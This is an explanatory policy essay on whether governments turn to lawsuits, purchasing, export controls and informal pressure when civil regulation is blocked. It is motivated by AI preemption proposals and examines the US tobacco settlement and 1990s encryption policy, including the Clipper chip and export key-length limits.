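# What governments do when AI regulation is blocked: criminal law, purchasing, lawsuits, export controls and informal pressure as substitutes

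## Ways to govern a technology, and what counts as substitution

Governments usually control the risks of a technology through civil regulation, meaning rules that a legislature or an agency sets in advance and enforces with orders and civil fines. When a court strikes the rules down, a higher level of government forbids them, or the legislature cannot agree on any, officials who still want to change what companies do may turn to prosecutions, lawsuits, purchasing contracts, export licences or informal pressure on chief executives. Whether they will do this with artificial intelligence (AI) is now a question in the United States, after proposals in 2025 to bar the states from enforcing AI laws for a period of years. Scholars have already tested in other fields whether blocked governments switch tools, with mixed results.

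Policy scholars call each of these means a policy instrument, a term for any way a government tries to change behaviour, such as a rule, a tax, a contract or a prosecution. Boyd (2021), in *The Poverty of Theory*, defines it as "a discrete method or mechanism that structures action" to address a particular problem, but he also criticises the idea. Writing about climate policy, he argues that governments do not simply pick the right tool from a menu, and that scholars who imagine they do overlook the people and institutions that make a policy work. His warning applies to any theory that a government simply switches to another instrument when one is unavailable.

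Five instruments could substitute for civil regulation. Under criminal law, a prosecutor charges a company or its managers with an offence, and the prospect of conviction, fines or prison gives them a reason to change their conduct. In purchasing, an agency writes conditions into its contracts or stops buying, and a supplier that wants the revenue complies. In litigation, a government sues under existing law, and the company changes its conduct because a judge orders it to or because it would rather settle. Under export controls, a company needs a licence to send certain goods or technical knowledge abroad, and faces penalties if it sends them without one. With informal pressure, which Americans also call jawboning, officials ask or threaten without a legal order, and the company complies because it fears how they could use their other powers.

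### Hood's four resources

In the 1980s, the political scientist Christopher Hood classified policy instruments by the government resource they use. His model "remains the orthodoxy", according to the review article *Procedural policy tools in theory and practice*. The four resources are nodality, authority, treasure and organisation. Nodality, roughly "information", is a government's place at the centre of information networks. Authority is the "power to demand, forbid, guarantee, adjudicate", in the words of Hood's later co-author Margetts (2015), in the lecture *Citizens, Governments and Information in a Changing Digital World*. Treasure is money, or anything else the government can exchange. Organisation means people, land, buildings and equipment. Most instruments draw on more than one resource, and Hood classed each by the one on which its success depends.

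Civil regulation, prosecution, government lawsuits and export licensing all use authority. This is one reason substitution is possible, since a government that loses one use of authority keeps the others. Purchasing uses treasure. Informal pressure often works because authority backs it, although officials only talk and so appear to be using information. Organisation is easier to overlook. If the engineers and toxicologists work for the agency that has no power to act, a prosecutor who steps in may have to do without them.

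*The Policy Instrument Approaches* (2017), a short guide from the International Public Policy Association (IPPA), notes that this scheme treats government as a "black box" and radically simplifies what goes on inside. These inner workings matter a good deal for substitution, because one part of government is often blocked while the new instrument comes from another.

### How a civil channel closes

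A civil channel can close in at least six ways, which differ in whom they stop and how firmly. Federal preemption displaces state law but leaves Congress free to act. Legal immunity protects a class of companies from liability for certain conduct, as US law protects online platforms over much of what their users post. A constitutional ruling bars a kind of rule until the court overrules the decision or the country amends its constitution. An agency may lack authority because the statute that created it does not cover the product. A veto can stop a bill that the legislature had the power to pass, and so can a deadlock.

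Last, a government may itself have a policy against regulating. Department of Justice Canada's *There Ought to Be a Law!* recounts that Canada's broadcasting regulator once announced it would not regulate new media services on the internet, because doing so would not further the objectives of the Broadcasting Act. Such a policy is a weak block, since the people who adopted it can drop it. If a government renounces rules and then prosecutes or threatens companies for the same ends, civil regulation was unavailable only because the government did not want it, and what needs explaining is why it preferred the other tool.

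Regulation can also be only partly blocked. Courts can leave a regulator the power to write rules but make each rule slower and riskier to issue. A long debate about car safety, discussed below, concerns whether that is enough to push an agency towards other instruments.

### What makes an instrument crude

Critics often call the substitutes crude. The word can be more than an insult if it refers to definite features that an instrument has or lacks, and five are worth checking:

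- companies can know the standard in advance;
- the measure fits the risk closely;
- people with technical expertise design and apply it;
- the company gets a hearing and can go to court;
- the measure takes effect before harm occurs.

An instrument is crude if it lacks several of these. Civil regulation sometimes lacks one or more of the five, and the substitutes almost always have at least one. A criminal trial, for example, gives the defendant about as full a hearing as any legal system offers, but it usually comes after the damage. A condition in a purchasing contract can apply well before any damage, but it binds only companies that sell to the government.

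*Clean Air at What Cost?*, van der Kamp's study of what she calls "blunt force" regulation, opens with an extreme case from the Chinese city of Linyi in 2015. After inspectors found major pollution violations at 13 of the city's 15 largest companies, city leaders ordered 57 of the largest factories to stop production, including some that regulators had verified as compliant. They also cut the electricity to a whole industrial park at midnight without notice. These measures lacked known standards, close fit and a hearing. An official later said they had led to the loss of 60,000 jobs and to 100 billion renminbi (about 15 billion dollars) in defaulted loans. Fine-particle pollution in the city fell by 25% between January and May, though some of that may be the ordinary improvement from winter to spring. Van der Kamp's data from 269 Chinese cities also showed that factory closures cut pollution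 more than conventional enforcement did, although pollution tended to return once a campaign ended.

So a crude instrument can work, at least for a while, but its use does not by itself show that something blocked a better one. In the Chinese case, no court or statute had closed the civil channel, and China had pollution standards and the power to enforce them. Van der Kamp's explanation is that central leaders could not trust local officials to apply those standards, and that a total shutdown is much easier to verify from Beijing than the correct policing of many different factories.

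### The substitution hypothesis

Substitution means using a second instrument for an aim *because* the first was unavailable. The hypothesis is that governments regularly do this when civil regulation is blocked, turning instead to prosecutions, contracts, lawsuits, export controls or private threats, which are often cruder.

The closest precedent for this idea of substitution is an argument about campaign money. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the US Supreme Court upheld limits on what donors may give to candidates but struck down limits on what candidates may spend. This restricted the supply of money to candidates but not their demand for it. *The Hydraulics of Campaign Finance Reform* (Issacharoff and Karlan, 1999) argued that tighter limits would not remove the money, because political money, like water, "has to go somewhere". If gifts to candidates are limited, donors give to parties,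 and if gifts to parties are also limited, donors fund independent groups that run their own advertisements. In Wisconsin, independent spending rose steeply after contribution limits took effect in 1994. The paper also argued that reform shifts influence to less accountable groups, because candidates and parties have to appeal to many voters on many issues, whereas a single-issue group answers to almost nobody. Later work supports at least the claim that limits displace money. *Spillovers from Regulating Corporate Campaign Contributions* (Fremeth, Richter and Schaufele, 2018) found that limits on companies' campaign contributions produce large spillovers into lobbying.

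The argument changes when it is applied to governments, which make the rules, rather than to donors, whom the rules restrain. A donor already has the money and may spend it in any way the law does not forbid. An official may act only where a law grants the power, so officials can substitute one tool for another only if they have legal authority to use the second. Governments also have no fixed stock of will to regulate comparable to a donor's budget. A legislature that fails to pass a bill can turn to other business, in which case nothing has been displaced. The largest difference is that the donor who meets the limit is the same donor who goes around it, whereas a bill may die in Congress and a state attorney general who had no part in it may file a suit the next year. To call that suit a substitute, one has to show that it is connected to the failed bill. The claim about accountability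 carries over more easily, because a company can challenge a published rule in court but has a much harder time challenging an official's phone call.

Scholars have applied the hydraulic idea to governments before. In *The Uneasy Relationship Between Criminal Procedure and Criminal Justice* (1997), Stuntz argued that US courts had made prosecution more expensive by giving defendants more procedural rights, and that legislatures worked around the courts to bring the cost back down. They widened the definitions of crimes, set high mandatory sentences that frighten defendants into pleading guilty, and underfunded defence lawyers. But Stuntz conceded that these steps "would no doubt be politically attractive anyway", and that nobody could measure the effect he described.

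The car safety dispute is more useful because somebody tried to measure it. A 1966 law required federal regulators to write safety standards for new cars, a job that soon fell to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. In 1972 the agency lost three court cases over its rules. In one, the judges sent back a major standard because the agency had not specified its crash-test dummies closely enough. Courts were far more lenient about recalls of defective cars. Mashaw and Harfst, returning to their 1980s research in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (2017), report that by the mid-1980s the agency had largely stopped writing rules and turned to recalls instead. Many legal scholars repeated the finding.

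In *Testimony of Cary Coglianese* (2013), written for a US Senate subcommittee, Coglianese checked the earlier version of this story against the dates. The agency issued an average of 56 final rules a year from 1973 to 1976, slightly more than in the four years before its 1972 defeats, although its output should have fallen from 1973 if the defeats had paralysed it. The decline came later. Proposed rules fell somewhat sooner, but the sharp drop came after Congress decided in October 1974 to override an unpopular rule on devices that kept a car from starting until the driver buckled up. The recall figures were also flawed because they included recalls that manufacturers began themselves. Recalls that the agency began over defects fell right after the court losses. Coglianese thought it more plausible that rulemaking declined because the agency had finished its first burst of standards, public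 support had faded, or its budget had shrunk.

This is hard to answer if the claim is that a defeat in court makes an agency switch tools. Mashaw and Harfst now make a broader argument, blaming a "legal culture" that includes Congress and the White House as well as the courts. They call the agency's most dormant period, from about 1986 to 2002, "massively over-determined". That may well be right, but with so many causes working in the same direction, it is hard to tell how much the courts contributed.

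### Four checks and three rival explanations

The car dispute suggests what a convincing case of substitution would look like. It would pass four checks:

1. The block came before the turn to the new instrument.
2. The new instrument served the same aim as the missing rules.
3. Governments use the instrument less where the civil channel is open.
4. People who took part gave the block as their reason.

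Dates are usually the easiest to establish, and they can quickly disprove a claim of substitution, as they nearly did for car safety. Judging whether two measures have the same aim takes more care. Coglianese separated recalls over defects from recalls that enforce an existing standard, because a recall that enforces a rule cannot be replacing it. Comparison with places or periods where regulation was available is the strongest of the four tests but the hardest to apply, since few technologies have been handled by two similar governments of which only one was blocked from regulating.

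The reasons officials give deserve some suspicion. In hearings that began in 1974, agency officials defended their slow pace by telling legislators that almost every rule was likely to bring a lawsuit. The agency was still issuing rules at its usual rate. Two years later, a House committee report prepared by staff in consultation with the agency did not include the courts among the causes of delay it listed. Officials under criticism have an obvious reason to blame a legal obstacle, so a memo written before the criticism would be better evidence than testimony responding to it.

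Other explanations compete with substitution. One is that a shocking incident, such as a death or a disaster, leads prosecutors and attorneys general to act because the public expects it. They might have done the same with a full set of rules in place, in which case the timing should follow the incident and have little to do with the block. Another is political gain. A prosecution or a public quarrel with a large company brings attention that a technical standard does not. Stuntz's concession about criminal law applies here too, since an official may like the instrument for its own sake and use the block as an excuse.

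The remaining rival explanation is that governments habitually use several tools together. *Procedural policy tools in theory and practice* gives the example of a government that runs a stop-smoking campaign while it bans smoking in indoor public spaces and taxes cigarettes heavily. If a court struck down the ban, an observer might take the campaign and the tax for substitutes, even though the government would have used them anyway. A government can also make more use of a tool it already had after losing another. That would be partial substitution, and detecting it requires knowing how much the government used the tool before the block.

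## Tobacco: lawsuits in place of federal rules

In November 1998 the largest American cigarette companies agreed to pay 46 states $206 billion over 25 years and to give up much of their advertising. No legislature had voted for these payments or advertising limits. State attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, had sued the companies and negotiated the agreement. The explanation that states went to court because federal agencies could not regulate cigarettes is partly right, but the order of events does not fit it well.

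Congress had kept federal agencies from regulating cigarettes. In 1964 the Surgeon General, a senior federal health official, reported that smoking causes lung cancer, and the Federal Trade Commission moved to require warnings on packs and in advertisements. The next year, according to Luff's *Regulating Tobacco Through Litigation*, Congress passed an act that required a weaker warning, on packs only, and barred agencies and states from requiring any other warning on packs. Congress then exempted tobacco from four safety statutes, on labelling (1966), controlled substances (1970), consumer products (1972) and toxic substances (1976), according to Berman's *Smoking Out the Impact of Tobacco-Related Decisions on Public Health Law*. When a court held in 1975 that the Consumer Product Safety Commission could regulate cigarettes under a different law, Congress removed that power within a year.

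The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had always told Congress that it had no authority over ordinary cigarettes. It changed its position in the 1990s under Commissioner David Kessler. Its August 1996 rule classed nicotine as a drug and cigarettes as devices for delivering it. The rule banned sales to anyone under 18, made shops check the identification of buyers under 27, and restricted vending machines to adult-only places. It also limited most print advertisements to black-and-white text, kept billboards at least 1,000 feet from schools and playgrounds, and stopped companies from putting brand names on T-shirts or sponsored events.

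| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1965–1976 | Congress requires pack warnings but keeps tobacco out of federal safety law |
| Spring 1994 | Mississippi files the first state suit |
| August 1995 | The FDA proposes its rule |
| August 1996 | The FDA issues the rule |
| June 1997 | Companies and attorneys general agree on a deal that needs an act of Congress |
| 1998 | The bill fails, and a federal appeals court rules against the FDA |
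| November 1998 | 46 states sign the Master Settlement Agreement |
| 1999 | The federal government files its own suit |
| March 2000 | The Supreme Court rejects the FDA's claim of authority |
| June 2009 | A new statute gives the FDA authority over tobacco |

The state lawsuits multiplied while federal tobacco regulation looked more likely than it had in decades. Mississippi sued first, more than a year before the FDA proposed its rule and almost six years before the Supreme Court struck it down. By the end of May 1997, 31 more states had sued. The FDA had issued its rule by then, and a federal trial court upheld the agency's authority that year. The Supreme Court's ruling therefore cannot have caused the suits, and the states that followed Mississippi were not reacting to a defeat at the FDA.

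If a block pushed the states into court, it was Congress's long refusal to act, and the political scientist Martha Derthick doubts even that. In *Federalism and the Politics of Tobacco* (2001), she points out that legislatures were passing tobacco measures at the time. Federal health agencies counted 1,238 state laws on tobacco control by 1995. In 1992 Congress had threatened to cut certain health grants by up to 40% in states that failed to enforce bans on sales to minors. Eleven state legislatures raised cigarette taxes between 1995 and 1998. Adult smoking had already fallen by about half since the mid-1960s. Civil regulation was therefore at most partly blocked, although most anti-smoking activists found all this too slow and too patchy, and none of it governed how companies made cigarettes.

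### How the states sued

Smokers had been suing tobacco companies for decades before the state suits, but the companies had not paid any damages. Luff counts 813 cases filed in that period, of which 23 went to trial. In the later cases, jurors and judges tended to hold that smokers had accepted the risk.

That defence was harder to use against a state, because the state had not chosen to smoke. The states had paid for smokers' treatment under Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes that they fund jointly with the federal government. The Congressional Research Service's *Tobacco* explains that a state that has paid for someone's care can sue a third party that caused the illness and recover the cost. The states still had to show that the companies had done something wrong, such as hiding what they knew about the risks.

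The idea came from private injury lawyers, one of whom took it to Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore. Richard Scruggs, a lawyer who was Moore's partner in the case, commissioned a poll in four counties to see how a jury might vote. The results were bad for the state, even after Scruggs had the pollster drop everyone who disliked lawsuits in general. So the two men filed in a chancery court, where a judge decides without a jury. The judge later barred the companies from arguing that cigarette taxes and smokers' early deaths had saved the state money. According to Derthick, this ruling left the industry essentially defenceless, and the companies settled in July 1997 for $3.6 billion.

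Florida changed the law first. In the last week of its 1994 session, the legislature passed an amendment, without debate, that stopped defendants in the state's Medicaid suits from arguing that smokers had accepted the risk. It also let the state prove its losses with statistics instead of individual patients. A plaintiffs' lawyer had drafted the amendment, and few legislators may have known what they were voting for. Still, the legislature made the suit much easier to win, which complicates the view that the tobacco suits were a way around legislatures.

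Private lawyers financed the suits under contingency-fee contracts, paying the costs of a case in return for a share of any money recovered. An attorney general with such a contract did not have to ask the legislature for a budget. The lawyers' fees came to $1.43 billion in Mississippi, $3.43 billion in Florida and $3.3 billion in Texas. States awarded the contracts without open bidding and with little oversight.

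### Who decided

Derthick's main point about the suits is that the states "did not act as political communities or even as whole governments". Voters in 43 states elect the attorney general separately from the governor, and the office usually has broad traditional power to represent the public interest. Mississippi's governor went to court to stop Moore, arguing that only the governor could sue over Medicaid money, and lost. Ten Democratic attorneys general filed before the first Republican did.

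Later attorneys general had a simpler reason to join. Once four states had settled, smokers everywhere paid the companies' higher prices, but only those four states received money. Several of the remaining cases were weak. An Indiana judge dismissed the state's suit because the harm was "derivative and too remote", Idaho also lost its case, and Washington lost its Medicaid claim. Derthick concludes that the final deal was possible because most of the 46 attorneys general had weak cases or none.

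The pattern of state suits only partly supports the idea that lawsuits replaced missing legislation. Mississippi had weak tobacco laws and was keen to sue, as that idea would predict. But Massachusetts, which had one of the highest cigarette taxes in the country, fought hardest against a lenient settlement, and Virginia, North Carolina and Kentucky, with taxes of five cents a pack or less, never sued. In those four states, hostility to tobacco or dependence on it seems to explain both the laws and the decision whether to sue. Comparing states cannot settle whether lawsuits replaced federal rules, because the exemptions in federal law applied to every state.

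The participants' own reasons are mixed too. John Coale, one of the private lawyers, said that legislatures had "failed to regulate tobacco" and that somebody had to act. His explanation matches the substitution hypothesis, although his profession had billions of dollars in fees at stake. Derthick answers that the public was not asking for the suits. In five polls from 1997, between 64% and 76% of respondents mainly blamed smokers for their illnesses. Richard Daynard, a law professor who founded a project to promote tobacco suits in the mid-1980s, argued then that litigation could force up the price of cigarettes and bring out the companies' internal documents. At least one important advocate therefore thought of lawsuits as a policy instrument well before the states filed any.

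### A tax of about 40 cents a pack

The June 1997 agreement would have given the FDA authority over cigarettes and the companies some protection from lawsuits, but it needed an act of Congress. Senator John McCain rewrote the bill to satisfy anti-smoking groups. The companies turned against it and paid for an advertising campaign, and the bill died in 1998. The two sides then returned to private talks and reached the Master Settlement Agreement, which needed no vote in Congress.

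*Tobacco Regulation through Litigation* (Viscusi and Hersch 2010) argues that the payments were really a tax. Damages normally depend on what a defendant did in the past, but under the agreement a company's annual payments depend on how many cigarettes it sells now. The payments continue for ever, and would be due even on a perfectly safe cigarette. A company that entered the market after 1998, and so could not have deceived anyone in the 1960s, must pay a similar charge, because states had to pass laws requiring it to share in the money.

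Viscusi and Hersch put the charge at 33 cents a pack for the years 2004 to 2007, when the annual payment was $8 billion. Payments to the four states that settled separately bring the total to 40 cents. Before the agreement a pack cost $2.175 on average, so the 40 cents raised the price by 18.4% if the companies passed all of it on. Studies of demand suggest that a 10% rise in price reduces cigarette sales by 4% to 7%, so the charge should have cut sales by roughly 7% to 13%.

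The agreement also worked as a set of rules. It banned outdoor advertising, cartoon characters, branded merchandise, paid placement in films, free samples for young people and any marketing aimed at them. It limited sponsorship, closed the industry's two main trade associations, and stopped the companies from lobbying against measures to reduce youth smoking. Much of this overlaps with the FDA's 1996 rule, but the agreement left out the rule's identification checks and limits on vending machines.

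Critics feared that the deal would turn the industry into a cartel, since it taxed newcomers and made it hard for them to advertise. Viscusi and Hersch find little sign of this up to 2005. Philip Morris had 49% of the market in both 1998 and 2005. A standard index of concentration barely moved, from 3,327 to 3,336. The index adds up the squares of the firms' market shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. Two of the largest companies merged in that period. If one counts them as a single company throughout, concentration fell considerably, because discount brands gained market share.

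After the restrictions, the companies shifted their spending from advertising to discounts, which probably softened the price increase for some smokers. Total spending on advertising and marketing rose from $8.0 billion in 1998 to $13.0 billion in 2005, after adjusting for inflation, but price cuts, coupons and free-pack offers made up 93% of the 2005 total. Spending on everything else fell from about $1.9 billion to less than $0.8 billion, with outdoor advertising dropping from $353 million to under $10 million. The increase in total spending therefore doesn't prove that the restrictions failed, although people often cite it as proof.

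Their main complaint is about procedure. A tax normally needs a vote of the legislature. A major federal rule needs a statute behind it, a study of its costs and benefits, and a period for public comment. A small group of attorneys general and company lawyers instead negotiated both in secret. State trial courts approved the result, but no state legislature ratified it. Smokers, who would pay most of the charge, and future competitors were not represented in the talks. The division of the money was also political. New York accounted for 15.2% of the states' smoking-related medical costs and California for 8.6%, yet each received 13.0% of the settlement. Alabama, which had refused on principle to sue, got slightly more than its share of the costs.

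This complaint is much stronger against the payments than against the limits on advertising. Any state legislature could have raised its cigarette tax, and many were doing so, but the attorneys general bypassed the legislatures. For advertising, however, federal law prevented the states from adding their own health-based restrictions on cigarette ads. Congress had done little beyond banning commercials on radio and television, and by November 1998 an appeals court had ruled against the FDA. The deal with the companies therefore did substitute for national marketing rules that nobody was able to issue. It may even have gone further than a statute could, because the companies promised not to challenge it under the Constitution. In 2010, by contrast, a federal judge struck down a statutory ban on colour in tobacco marketing as a violation of free speech.

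### Smoking rates and state budgets

Adult smoking in the United States fell from 42.4% in 1965 to 9.1% in 2025, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *U.S. Adult Cigarette Smoking Continued to Fall in 2025* (2026). Among high-school students it fell from 36.4% in 1997 to 15.7% in 2013. The settlement accounts for only part of these declines. A study cited by Viscusi and Hersch estimated that the settlement reduced smoking by 13% among people aged 18 to 20 and by 5% among older adults, roughly the effect expected from the price increase alone.

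Ordinary taxes probably did more than the settlement. All but five states raised their cigarette taxes between 1998 and 2008, and twenty raised them by a dollar or more per pack, at least two and a half times the settlement charge. Viscusi and Hersch think the settlement encouraged these increases, which makes its full effect hard to isolate. Fortune (2026) attributes the long decline in smoking to taxes and prices, smoking bans, education campaigns and changing social norms.

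Very little of the money went to preventing smoking. The states had complained of medical costs and promised to protect children, but the agreement let them spend the payments as they liked. They allocated $56 billion between 2000 and 2005, with 30% going to health programmes, 22.9% to budget shortfalls and 3.5% to tobacco control. Kentucky still directs half of its payments to agriculture and none specifically to tobacco prevention, as lexingtonky.news reports in *Kentucky receives $94.4M tobacco settlement, but prevention funding lags*.

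Some states also borrowed against their future settlement payments, which gave them a financial stake in the industry they had sued. In 2003 an Illinois court ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.2 billion to a group of smokers. To appeal, the company had to post a $12 billion bond. Investors doubted that it could still pay the states, and the bonds backed by settlement money lost 20% of their value. A higher court later overturned the verdict. A regulator funded by general taxation would not have had this conflict of interest, although any government that relies on cigarette taxes has a similar one.

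### The federal racketeering suit

The federal government is a better candidate for substitution than the states, because the same administration lost one policy tool and then turned to another. President Clinton's FDA wrote the 1996 rule. In 1998 the appeals court rejected the rule and the settlement bill failed in Congress, and in 1999 Clinton's Justice Department sued the companies. This sequence is consistent with substitution, but also with a simpler explanation. The states had just won more than $200 billion, and Derthick says the federal government was following their example.

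The federal government's lawsuit did far less well financially than the states' lawsuits. A judge dismissed the claims for medical costs in 2000, leaving a civil claim under a racketeering statute, which covers organisations that commit a pattern of certain crimes. The government asked for $280 billion in past profits, but an appeals court ruled that the statute allowed only orders to prevent future wrongdoing. After a nine-month trial, the judge found in 2006 that the companies had conspired to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking. She banned terms such as "light" and "low tar", ordered the companies to publish corrections, and made them keep their documents open to the public for longer. A higher court upheld most of this in 2009, but the trial court did not order the content of the corrections until 2012. Federal regulators could have banned the word "light" much faster if Congress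 had let them.

### The documents and the 2009 statute

Luff defends the use of courts by comparing them with the actual alternatives. Congress weakened the warnings that the Federal Trade Commission tried to require. When broadcasters had to air anti-smoking messages alongside cigarette commercials, tobacco companies accepted a ban on the commercials, which also ended the requirement to air the messages. Courts were harder for the industry to control and could order it to hand over documents. Minnesota's settlement put a large collection of these online, where later plaintiffs could use them at little cost.

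Important industry documents came from a leak as well as from the states' lawsuits. A paralegal secretly copied papers at a law firm working for the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, and they eventually reached the FDA. In one of them, from 1963, the company's top lawyer wrote, "We are, then, in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". *Tobacco Unregulated* (Gilhooley, 2002) credits the FDA's investigation with revealing how manufacturers controlled the nicotine in cigarettes, even though the resulting rule failed. Courts and regulators both forced or coaxed information out of the industry, and each used what the other had found.

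Luff also admits that the suits recovered only about a twentieth of smoking's yearly cost to society, which the federal health agency estimated at $193 billion. Viscusi and Hersch would dispute that the states were owed anything. They calculate that smoking saved public and private budgets about 32 cents a pack in 1995, because smokers die earlier and draw less in pensions and nursing care. The estimates differ partly because Luff includes lost productivity, while Viscusi and Hersch count these savings against the cost. Mississippi called the argument "ghoulish", but it was a serious point about how much the states had lost, and the companies never got to make it at a trial there.

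The best argument for the lawsuits is that they helped bring about a federal law. Viscusi and Hersch, although critical of the settlement, trace the 2009 Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act to the attempt to settle the states' cases. The 1997 proposal would have given the FDA authority over tobacco, required larger warnings and limited the use of the word "light". The industry was willing to accept these terms in return for protection from lawsuits. By March 2001, Philip Morris publicly supported a law that would give the FDA limited authority. The 2009 act gave the agency power over the content and labelling of cigarettes, and industry fees pay for the regulation.

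The suits alone probably would not have produced the 2009 act. It came eleven years after the settlement, and the FDA's failed rule had also put the question before Congress. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that rule in *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation* (2000), by a vote of five to four, according to the Sandra Day O'Connor Institute. The majority reasoned that the existing statute would force the FDA to ban any product it considered unsafe for every use. The FDA considered cigarettes unsafe in this way, but Congress had made clear that they should stay on the market. In 2009 Congress resolved this conflict by giving the FDA power over cigarettes while forbidding it to ban them all or to require zero nicotine. Neither the FDA using the old drug law nor a group of attorneys general could have made that compromise.

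Passing a statute also did not make the government's commitment permanent. In April 2025 the administration dismissed nearly all the staff of the main federal office for preventing tobacco use, according to the American Lung Association's *State of Tobacco Control 2026* (2026). The settlement payments still continue because the companies owe them under a contract with the states.

Pressure from outside the legislature can also lead to worse law. The moves by federal agencies in the 1960s ended in statutes that protected the industry, and in 1987 New Jersey passed a law that eliminated an important part of a smoker's pending case. The tobacco model is also not easy to copy. From late 1998, 39 local governments and one state sued gun manufacturers, but after two years judges in four cities had dismissed their cases, and Derthick thought the tobacco settlement was unlikely to be repeated. The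 cigarette companies settled because many states sued at once and the potential losses were enormous. Those conditions may not hold for later targets, including the AI developers that now face public nuisance suits.

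## Encryption: export controls, purchasing and prosecution in place of a mandate

Unlike the cigarette companies, the makers of encryption products faced mostly one opponent, the US federal government. Since the early 1990s, the government has wanted a way to read encrypted messages, but Congress has never passed a law requiring companies to provide one. Officials instead tried purchasing, export controls, criminal investigations and court orders.

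Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. An attacker without the key can try every possible value, and each extra bit (binary digit) in the key doubles the number of values to try. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, which a roomful of 1990s computers could search in days or hours. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup>, too many for any computer to search. If a company holds the key, police with a warrant can make it unlock the data. With end-to-end encryption, only the users' devices have the keys, so the company cannot unlock the data.

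Strong encryption was largely confined to governments until the 1970s. The computer scientist Steve Bellovin, quoted in Gizmodo's *The Short Life and Humiliating Death of the Clipper Chip* (2023), says officials began to worry about civilian cryptography in the middle of that decade. The National Security Agency (NSA) feared losing intelligence from the foreign communications it intercepts, and the FBI feared that encryption would make wiretapped conversations unintelligible.

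### The law that Congress would not pass

In 1991 a Senate crime bill included a nonbinding clause urging makers of communications equipment to let the government obtain the plain text of messages. Civil liberties groups and the industry objected, and the sponsor dropped the clause. In 1994 Congress required telephone companies to keep their networks open to wiretaps, but excused them from decrypting a customer's messages unless the company had supplied the encryption and held the key.

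Congress came closest to a mandate in 1997, when the House Intelligence Committee, with the support of FBI director Louis Freeh, approved a bill that would have required encryption products sold in the United States to give police access. Another committee voted down a similar amendment, and the bill never reached the floor. Two senators circulated a draft with a similar aim in 2016 but never introduced it.

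The block on a mandate was weak. Officials lacked the votes, and for long periods the White House did not ask for them, but no court had forbidden a mandate and no higher government had overridden one. In February 1993 the FBI, the NSA and the Justice Department argued in a briefing paper, later released under the Freedom of Information Act, that technical solutions would work only if every encryption product contained them, and that this would require legislation. Yet two months later the White House announced a voluntary scheme.

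### The Clipper chip

The scheme relied on key escrow, the practice of depositing a copy of a key with somebody else. The NSA designed a chip, called Clipper, to scramble telephone calls. The government split each chip's unique built-in key into two halves and gave them to two agencies. During a call, the chip also sent a short block of data that identified it and contained an encrypted copy of the key for that call. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could get both halves from the agencies and combine them to unlock the call. In a report on cryptography policy, the computing society ACM (1994) described the plan as "a voluntary program" that would improve privacy while meeting the needs of law enforcement. The White House adopted it in February 1994, and EPIC, a privacy group that keeps an archive of the dispute, records that the standards agency NIST and the Treasury were to hold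 the keys.

Clipper was formally a purchasing standard. The notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, called use of the devices "totally voluntary" even for federal agencies. The standard's legal effect was small. It let agencies specify escrowed encryption in contracts without first obtaining a waiver from the existing federal standard. Officials hoped more broadly that government orders would make Clipper phones cheap and common, and that private buyers would then choose them too. AT&T had planned to sell a telephone scrambler with ordinary encryption, but officials persuaded it to use Clipper instead, and the Justice Department ordered about 9,000 of the devices. Clipper relied on the promise of government purchases, whereas in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, discussed later, the government threatened to stop buying.

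Private customers did not follow. According to the Crypto Museum, AT&T's model was the first and only telephone scrambler built on the chip. Nearly all the public comments on the standard had been hostile, and in a 1994 poll for *Time* and CNN, 80% of respondents opposed the chip after hearing what it was. The same year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could make the chip accept a false version of the data block that police needed. The user would then have the NSA's strong encryption without the police access that the government had designed the system to provide.

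Historians disagree about which of these troubles was decisive. The Crypto Museum credits free encryption programs, which spread too widely for the government to stop. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* argues that the decisive factor was the industry's warning that key escrow would limit the global growth of American technology companies. The commercial explanation accounts better for what happened next, because the administration kept the idea of escrow and changed the terms it offered to exporters. Blaze's discovery embarrassed the government, but engineers could have repaired that flaw, and foreign banks would still not have wanted a telephone whose keys the US government held. NIST formally withdrew the standard as obsolete two decades later, as *The US government bids adieu to Clipper Chip* recounts.

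Clipper is the best candidate for substitution among the 1990s tools, because the briefing paper shows that officials knew, before they chose purchasing, that a mandate would work better. But they seem to have thought of purchasing as a first step towards a law, or as a test of how much they could achieve without one, rather than as a replacement for a mandate they had given up on.

### Export limits on key length

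Export controls on encryption long predated the Clipper proposal. The United States classed encryption as a munition, and a company needed a State Department licence to sell it abroad. From 1992, mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits could get quick approval, but stronger products usually could not. The controls were at first meant to protect the NSA's ability to read foreign messages, not to make up for the lack of a domestic mandate.

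The controls still weakened American products at home. A company that sold software worldwide had to either maintain two versions or ship one weak version to everybody. Netscape offered Americans a browser with 128-bit encryption and the rest of the world a 40-bit version, but many Americans ended up with the weaker one because they had to show they were eligible before downloading the stronger one. In 1996 Lotus sold a foreign edition of its Notes software with 64-bit keys but gave the NSA a way to recover 24 of the bits, which left the agency only 40 to guess.

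Officials understood this effect and came to use it. Blaze writes in his retrospective, *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, that export licensing was a strong enough threat to keep strong encryption out of American products and standards. The incentive to adopt Clipper was that the government would let companies export it freely. In October 1996 the administration made the bargain explicit by offering to let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop systems from which the government could recover keys. The government was now using a rule about foreign sales to get a change in product design that Congress had not ordered. This was partial substitution, because the government already had export controls for another purpose.

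The export limit on key length failed because it was too low to protect users and foreign competitors did not have to observe it. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, used idle computers to break a message encrypted with Netscape's 40-bit version in eight days. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States in 1999. American companies were losing sales to foreign products whose encryption the NSA could not break.

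The policy continued to weaken security after it ended. In 2015, researchers found that many websites and browsers still supported the old "export-grade" keys, and that an attacker could force a modern connection to use them. Nobody had needed these keys for fifteen years, but engineers had never removed support for them.

### Zimmermann, Bernstein and the rules of 2000

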